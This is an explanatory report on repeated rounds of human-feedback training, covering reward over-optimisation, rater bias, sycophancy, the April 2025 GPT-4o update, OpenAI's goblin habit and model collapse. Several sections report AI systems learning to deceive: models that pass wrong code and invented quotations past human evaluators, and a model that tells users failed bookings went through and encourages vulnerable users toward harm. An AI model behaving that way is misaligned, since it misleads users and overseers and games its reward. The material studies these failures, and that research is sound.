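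Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring replies, which influence training the most, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the two reward models. By this measure, the gap widened again at high divergence in every round, most sharply in the first.

The main purpose of the experiment was to find out what a developer should carry over from one round to the next.

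| What to carry over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds; newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | Newest only; average score; lowest score; average of the models' parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model; previous round's policy; a blend of the two | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

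Keeping all the comparisons seems to help mostly because there are more of them. When Wolf and colleagues took samples from every round but kept the total at 1,000, the policy did only slightly better than with the newest data alone. Their rounds were very small. Gao and colleagues had found almost no learning below about 2,000 comparisons, although with different models, so the second thousand may have been unusually valuable here. A developer who collects 20,000 comparisons a round might gain less from the old ones. The main drawback of keeping them is longer reward model training, and Anthropic and Meta both kept theirs.

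Combining old and new reward models helped more when the models were larger. At 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest of their scores worked almost as well as keeping all the data. The drawback is that every reward model has to score every reply during training.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy keeps the training already done, but it also keeps the damage from over-optimisation. Policies that had over-optimised in the first round did so again in the second, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the replies, which leaves the policy with few better alternatives to learn from. Blending the old policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst cases.

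Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round builds on the last. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the version closest to that assumption did worst, partly because every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, even after the gold score had begun to fall. A developer who checked with real raters and stopped in time would start the next round from a better policy. Restarting from the original model is safer when nobody can tell exactly when the score peaked, although it limits how far the policy can eventually move.

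Repeated rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. They have converged when training a policy on the reward model, collecting judgements of the policy's replies and retraining the reward model produces the same reward model again. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem under which repeated retraining converges. One of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's replies, and reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet it.

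### What a simulated rater leaves out

Because the gold model is right by definition in all these simulations, they can measure how well new data corrects a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but not whether raters prefer the right things. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If people choose replies that only appear to meet their wishes, those choices are a second source of over-optimisation that no gold model can reveal.

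A gold model also applies the same standard in the fourth round as in the first. Human raters gain experience, get tired, receive new instructions and find later replies harder to judge. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may have similarities to one another that they don't share with people. If so, a gold model's preferences would be easier to learn than a person's, and real over-optimisation could be worse than in the simulations.

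Random disagreement is easier to simulate. Aouad and colleagues repeated some of their tests with noisy choices, which changed about a third of the labels, and the gains still grew in roughly the same slow way. Consistent human errors, however, would not average out over more rounds.

### Choosing which replies to have rated

One way to keep the replies in a new round varied is to run several trained policies at once. Bai and colleagues did this with policies from different rounds and different stages of training. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta did something similar for Llama 2 and also varied how randomly the model sampled its replies.

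Xiong and colleagues developed a theory of what the second reply should be. They assume that quality depends on a list of measurable features, such as length or the presence of a source. Let $\delta$ be the difference in features between two replies, and $\delta_i$ the difference in the $i$-th past comparison. The uncertainty about which reply is better is then proportional to:

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i\delta_i\delta_i^{\top}$$

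The constant $\lambda$ keeps the uncertainty finite when there is no data. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and raters have already judged 100 pairs that differed only by one unit of length. For another pair like that, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. For a pair that differs only by one unit in a feature that no past pair varied, the uncertainty is 1, so the rater's time is better spent on that pair.

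Their method always takes one reply in each pair from the best policy so far. If the existing data is varied enough, the other can come from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. The prompted baseline can therefore stay useful in later rounds as a source of replies for comparison. If the data isn't varied enough, the other reply should come from a policy that differs from the current best in the most uncertain ways. The method lets this second policy move only as far from the current best as the information gained justifies.

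Xiong and colleagues proved that, with this kind of exploration, the process finds a nearly optimal policy even if the original data covered very little. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of features, and halving the remaining error takes about four times as many comparisons. This number doesn't depend on the size of the language model. The proof guarantees that at least one of the policies along the way will be good, so the developer still has to test them all and pick one.

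In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features that matter, and how to measure a large neural network's uncertainty is still unsolved. Developers use substitutes, such as training five reward models and seeing where they disagree, or pairing an ordinary reply with the one the current reward model ranks highest among several.

The highest- and lowest-scoring replies do not always make the best training pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested the common practice of sampling many replies, scoring them with a reward model and training the policy on the highest and the lowest. Sampling more replies did not steadily improve the results, and it made them worse for a Llama model already tuned to follow instructions. The reward model's errors are also most likely among the highest scores, so a person should check whether the top reply is really the better one. A terrible reply is a poor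 choice for the rejected side of the pair, because it teaches the policy to avoid something it hardly ever writes.

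## Which errors do fresh human ratings fail to correct?

A new round of ratings corrects a reward model where it disagrees with the raters, but not where most raters share the same mistake, because the model learns to match their choices. Suppose a user writes that bread keeps best in the fridge and asks how to wrap it. One reply agrees and gives wrapping tips, and another explains that bread goes stale faster in the cold. If raters slightly favour the agreeable reply, the next batch of comparisons will show the same preference.

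More data only makes raters' preference for agreeable replies clearer. If raters choose the agreeable reply 55 per cent of the time, the observed share in 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the reward model could easily miss the preference. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, and the reward model will almost certainly learn to reward agreement.

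Having several people judge each pair also fails to correct errors that each rater is more likely than not to make. If five raters each independently pick the correct reply with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If the false reply is more persuasive and that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

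### How training enlarges a slight bias

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, the new policy is the starting model with each reply reweighted by its score:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

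Here $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If replies that agree with the user all score $\Delta$ higher than replies that correct the user, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If raters are nearly indifferent and prefer the agreeing reply 55 per cent of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.20 under the Bradley-Terry model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that agreed with the mistaken user 20 per cent of the time before training would agree 65 per cent of the time afterwards.

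The effect of another round depends on which model it starts from. If the developer goes back to the original model and collects new ratings with the same bias, agreement is 65 per cent again. If training continues from the new policy, with the KL penalty measured from that policy, agreement rises to 93 per cent. Restarting therefore keeps the error from growing but does not remove it.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that, under weak optimisation, whether training makes agreement more or less common depends on the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing reply, not on how often that reply wins. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The agreeing reply wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so training makes agreement slightly rarer because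 the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement more common instead.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to stay factual. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Reranking more candidates made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Replies written under such instructions may differ from a model's usual ones, so the percentage is less certain than the link between the score gap and the change in behaviour.

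### Do raters really prefer agreement?

The best early evidence comes from Anthropic's 2022 data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from this data using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right on 71 per cent of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

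Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the strongest. Truthful replies were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the bias is small, like the 55 per cent in the bread example.

Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user states the false belief, and one reply supports it while another corrects it. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the false reply to a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the false reply 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The false replies were unusually persuasive,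 because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

A more accurate judge would have selected far fewer sycophantic replies. On the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic and kept the one the judge rated best. About 75 per cent of the kept replies were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model was the judge, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

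The reward model used to train Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But reranking responses with the same reward model made a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 less likely to repeat such mistakes or to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices in that stage cannot be the only cause.

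*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined when sycophancy appears in training, using 13 versions of open models from five families. The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behaviour. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included supervised fine-tuning, so example conversations may teach some of this behaviour before any rater compares replies.

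The way a developer collects ratings may also affect sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate replies to messages they wrote, because they may share the mistaken beliefs in those messages. If so, Anthropic's method, in which crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, should produce a more sycophantic assistant than Sparrow's method. Nobody has tested this directly.

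Besides agreement, shared errors include biases that come from shifts in the raters' own state, for which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies of sycophancy do not examine how people perceive the replies. A count of changed answers therefore doesn't show which replies users would recognise as flattery.

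### Answers that convince without being correct

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. Each answer came with a supporting argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

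The table shows the results for three ways of rewarding the model. The third column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
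| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

True correctness barely increased in any of the three. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. After training, the model's wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, but they often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One evaluator accepted a program that passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 per cent, but the evaluator found the fault because the code was clearer. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics.

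These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not see the story at all. Under those conditions the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give convincing answers.

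The three then repeated one of the reading experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52 to 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model but removed the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human study or retrain a model on the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings.

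The original researchers defend the setup in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that real raters lack the time to check a long document. The second point is fair. The experiment models well what happens when whoever supplies the reward cannot check the answer, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

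Wen and colleagues had also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and human evaluators' acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. This supports the same conclusion as the critique, that the damage comes from a reward that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that better information can prevent much of it.

### Ratings from users

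Paid raters are expensive, but chatbot users click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for free. These clicks come from the people the assistant is meant to serve and can be very informative about what they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with users' reactions across ten past updates to a deployed chatbot. But the paper recommends using the model only alongside separate checks on facts, safety and helpfulness, because on its own it mainly captures a positive tone.

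Users rarely know whether advice was good when they click thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains on such clicks over several rounds. In each round, the latest version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied their thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the Llama model on those ratings. Every round therefore used fresh feedback on the current model.

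Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down. When simulated users wanted approval for drug use or violence, it learned to encourage them. New feedback could not correct these behaviours because it rewarded them.

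The model also learned to treat users differently. In one version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model gave those users harmful encouragement and the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

The remedies only partly helped. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, although it improved the test scores. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the result and began talking users out of booking instead.

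These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment does not show how common such behaviour would be. It does identify a difference in how much a model knows about users and paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, whereas it can learn much more about a user from their messages. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who chatted with the model themselves, fall in between.

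### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

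OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing reward signals.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

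The experts' unease was the better warning because the other human evidence had the same flaw as the training data. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in a trial that counts those clicks.

OpenAI is much surer of what it did than of why the model changed:

| Part of the explanation | How firmly OpenAI states it |
|---|---|
| The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
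| It added a reward based on users' clicks | As fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | As likely |
| Each of the changes contributed | As possible, in an early assessment |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

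OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite, attributing the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that removed the new reward and left everything else unchanged, so the case is only moderate evidence that users' clicks caused the sycophancy. It is strong evidence that an experienced developer's checks can miss this kind of failure.

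OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in its system prompt, and to let more users test new versions before release. In the fuller account, it also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behaviour problems even if user trials went well. It planned to offer an optional early trial for some updates and to announce even small changes, along with their known limitations.

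### Asking again after the outcome

A rating is more informative when the rater knows how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings given at the end of the chat and others on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the rater knew whether the product had met the customer's needs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcome.

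If the judge has to guess how good the purchase will be, the assistant can raise its rating by making the product sound better. Delaying the rating until the judge has seen a simulated outcome removes this incentive, as long as the outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about the product. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulation is not fully accurate.

They then recruited 200 people to each talk to one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. True benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

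| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. More of these immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies. Its customers had one clear requirement that the product either met or did not, so the results were easier to score afterwards than those of most requests to a general assistant.

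### Which correction suits which task?

A developer that knows which way raters lean can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest adjustment that stops training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty on replies that agree with a false claim. If agreeing replies all score $\Delta$ too high, the penalty is $\Delta$. In the bread example, subtracting 0.20 from the score of each agreeing reply would keep agreement at its original 20 per cent.

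This part of their work is theoretical, though they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under reranking. The method needs software that reliably detects agreement, including agreement that a reply implies by leaving something out, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also needs training requests where the developer knows the user is wrong.

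Length is easier to measure than agreement, but penalising it can still do harm because some questions need long answers. As noted earlier, correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation, which suggests that removing one known bias leaves others for the policy to exploit.

Checks against known answers avoid the raters' bias, but only for the part of a reply they cover. Wen and colleagues' programs had an average of 34 tests each. Rewarding only the two simplest tests produced code that fooled people, while rewarding programs for passing all of the tests made them more accurate. On the reading questions, rewarding the correct choice did not improve the quality of the argument, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

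| Task | Best available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and formal proofs | A full set of tests or a proof checker | Faults the tests don't cover, and code that is hard to read |
| Questions about a document or a settled fact | An answer key, or a rater with the whole source and time to read it | Errors in the source, and a bad argument for a right answer |
| Medical and legal questions | Qualified experts | Points on which experts disagree or share a mistake |
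| Shopping and bookings | A second rating once the outcome is known | Problems that appear later |
| Personal advice and political opinion | Experienced testers, and fact checks on any factual claims | Most of what makes the reply good or bad |

Judgements from experts and well-informed raters cost more, so a developer will have fewer of them. That trade is often worth making when the error is systematic. If ordinary raters pick the correct reply 45 per cent of the time, collecting more of their ratings will not train the reward model to prefer it. Experts who pick it 80 per cent of the time would make the right preference clear within a few dozen comparisons.

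Developers can also use questions with known answers to find where the ordinary raters need replacing. They can mix these questions into the raters' work and record how often the raters accept a wrong reply, as Wen and colleagues did. Repeating this in each round would show whether the policy is becoming more accurate or only more convincing, at least on questions of that kind.

Raters have no correct answer to check personal advice against, and its results may take months to appear. OpenAI said one of the main lessons of the GPT-4o update was that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less often a year earlier.

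## What happens when a model's outputs train its successors?

A reward can also spread a habit that nobody meant to encourage. If developers then train new models on a model's replies, the habit can pass to them even after the reward has gone. OpenAI described such a case in April 2026.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

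GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt was only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. Its researchers compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. The case is evidence of a flawed reward, but it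 doesn't show what raters like, because OpenAI does not say whether human judgements shaped the reward.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI then searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

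OpenAI infers a feedback loop from these findings. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded replies mention goblins, and the model starts to mention them more often. Some of its outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nerdy responses contained most of the goblins | Measured in ChatGPT's responses |
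| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured in outputs from training |
| Mentions also rose without the Nerdy prompt | Measured during training |
| Nerdy training caused that wider rise | Inferred from the parallel increases |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words | Found by searching the data |
| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | Inferred, with no published experiment that removed only those outputs |

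GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Training on reused outputs would explain this, but the faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. There is strong evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins, but only moderate evidence that reused data carried them into the next model.

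OpenAI took four steps:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell.
- It removed the reward signal that favoured creatures.
- It filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.
- It told GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex to avoid the subject. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

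The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, but it worked here because a program can search for the word "goblin", and the flattery in the GPT-4o update had no comparable word to search for.

### A toy model of copying

A small preference can add up when each model imitates the replies that raters chose from the previous model. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's replies has some trait, such as a creature metaphor. When a rater compares two replies and only one has the trait, she picks it 60 per cent of the time. The next model then learns to imitate the chosen replies.

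Both replies have the trait with probability $p^2$, and exactly one has it with probability $2p(1-p)$. The trait's share in the next model is therefore:

$$p'=p^2+0.6\times2p(1-p)=1.2p-0.2p^2$$

If the trait starts in 5 per cent of replies, it appears in 6.0 per cent after one round, 11.7 per cent after five and a quarter after ten. It passes half in the sixteenth round. No single increase is large, so a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor could easily miss the trend.

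Now suppose a share $\alpha$ of every training set comes from the original source, where the trait stays at 5 per cent:

$$p'=0.05\,\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1.2p-0.2p^2)$$

| Share from the original source | Trait after five rounds | Trait in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 100% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 50% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

Even a small share of original data limits how common the trait becomes, but the trait can still grow a lot. While the trait is rare, selection multiplies its share by about 1.2 each round. Mixing in original data cancels that growth when its share of the mixture, $\alpha$, exceeds about a sixth, because $1.2(1-\alpha)$ is then below 1.

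The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the two replies are independent draws from the latest model, that the raters' preference never changes, and that nothing else about the replies affects the choice. It also assumes that the next model exactly reproduces the trait's share in its training data, which would require unlimited data and perfect learning. Because the calculation has no reward model, it describes supervised fine-tuning on chosen replies rather than RLHF.

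The formula is the two-candidate case of a more general one in Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Give each reply a weight $w=e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. With $K$ candidates, one round of selection and copying multiplies the probability of a reply $x$ by the average of this fraction over the other candidates $x_1,\dots,x_{K-1}$:

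$$\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x)+w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_{K-1})}$$

If raters prefer replies with the trait 60 per cent of the time, $w$ is 1.5 times as large for those replies. A rare trait then grows by a factor of about 1.2 per round when raters choose between two replies, and 1.33 when they choose among four. Showing raters four replies, as Sparrow's builders did, would raise the trait from 5 to 18 per cent in five rounds if each new model copied the winning replies.

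RLHF can change a model much faster than copying does. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited number of candidates, $t$ rounds of copying give the same result as RLHF with a KL coefficient of $1/t$. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to ten rounds. It multiplies the odds of the trait by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and raises its frequency from 5 to 75 per cent in a single round of training, provided the reward model has learned the preference correctly and training finds the best policy.

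### How training narrows what a model writes

When one kind of reply becomes more common, others become rarer. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible replies:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Anthropic's researchers worried in 2022 that RLHF tends to lower the entropy of a model's outputs, which would give the next round of raters less varied replies to choose from. If a model gives short answers half the time and long ones half the time, its entropy over these two options is 0.69 nats, and a rater comparing two replies sees one of each 50 per cent of the time. If training shifts the split to 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats and the rater sees one of each only 18 per cent of the time. At 99 and 1 per cent, the figures are 0.06 nats and 2 per cent.

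Anthropic's practice of running several versions of the model at once partly solved this problem. Early versions have changed less, so they still write some replies that later versions no longer write. But all the versions were trained from the same starting model, so they cannot supply replies that it never wrote.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure this loss thoroughly, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summarising and on following instructions, drawing 16 replies to each of 500 requests. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of replies to the same request. It also reduced variety between replies to different requests, but by less and only on some measures. However, the RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of request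 better than the supervised fine-tuned ones.

This happens partly because RLHF amplifies slight preferences, as it does with sycophancy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that this also removes harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms. If a model uses each synonym half the time and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, the best policy with a KL coefficient of 0.1 uses the first 98 per cent of the time. One round of training the model to copy the replies raters chose would raise that share only to 55 per cent.

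Training data can make a model's outputs less varied before any preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose developers released versions from every stage. The Think line first learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader collection that included outputs from several OpenAI models. The table shows how much variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a share of the original language model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

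| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Training the model to imitate two others removed more variety than all the later stages combined. Instruct regained some of that variety from the broader data, although its training history makes the comparison less reliable than one between two separate runs. Versions that went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their variety on average. That training mostly used checkable rewards, so the figure doesn't show that RLHF with human raters is harmless to variety.

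Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of short programming problems. A model can also improve while losing variety. For stories, the trained models lost 63 per cent of their variety but won more than 97 per cent of comparisons with the original model.

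Different companies' models may also be converging. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 models each gave 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a self-help page. A program scored pairs of replies for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical. A model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. For replies from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

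These figures overstate the problem if replies to the same request are bound to look alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored the similarity of pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

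In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models the same request, 80.5 per cent of replies used the river and the rest used many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The rarer images still appear, so raters could choose them if the software showed them more often, for example by prompting for varied candidates.

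None of these studies follows a model through repeated rounds of human feedback. The nearest evidence is from *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), which describes a system that suggests ways for users to start a conversation. Versions trained on more recent data about users' interests were more useful, but their suggestions gradually became less varied.

### Model collapse

When each model in a sequence is trained on the previous one's outputs, the models can lose variety even if nobody selects the outputs they prefer. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). At first, the models stop producing rare outputs. Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

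Chance alone can eliminate rare kinds of reply when a model's outputs train its successor. If one kind of reply has probability $q$ and the next training set contains $M$ replies, that kind is missing from the set with probability $(1-q)^M$. For a reply that occurs once in 10,000 and a set of 10,000 replies, this is 37 per cent. A model that learns only from that set cannot recover what is missing, and the next generation can lose more of what remains in the same way. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in the training method add further errors.

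Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a series of successors, each on the previous model's outputs. To produce this training data, each model generated 64-token continuations of 64-token passages from the original articles. Later models predicted real text less well. They increasingly produced text that the first model would have rated most likely, along with some that it would never have generated. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

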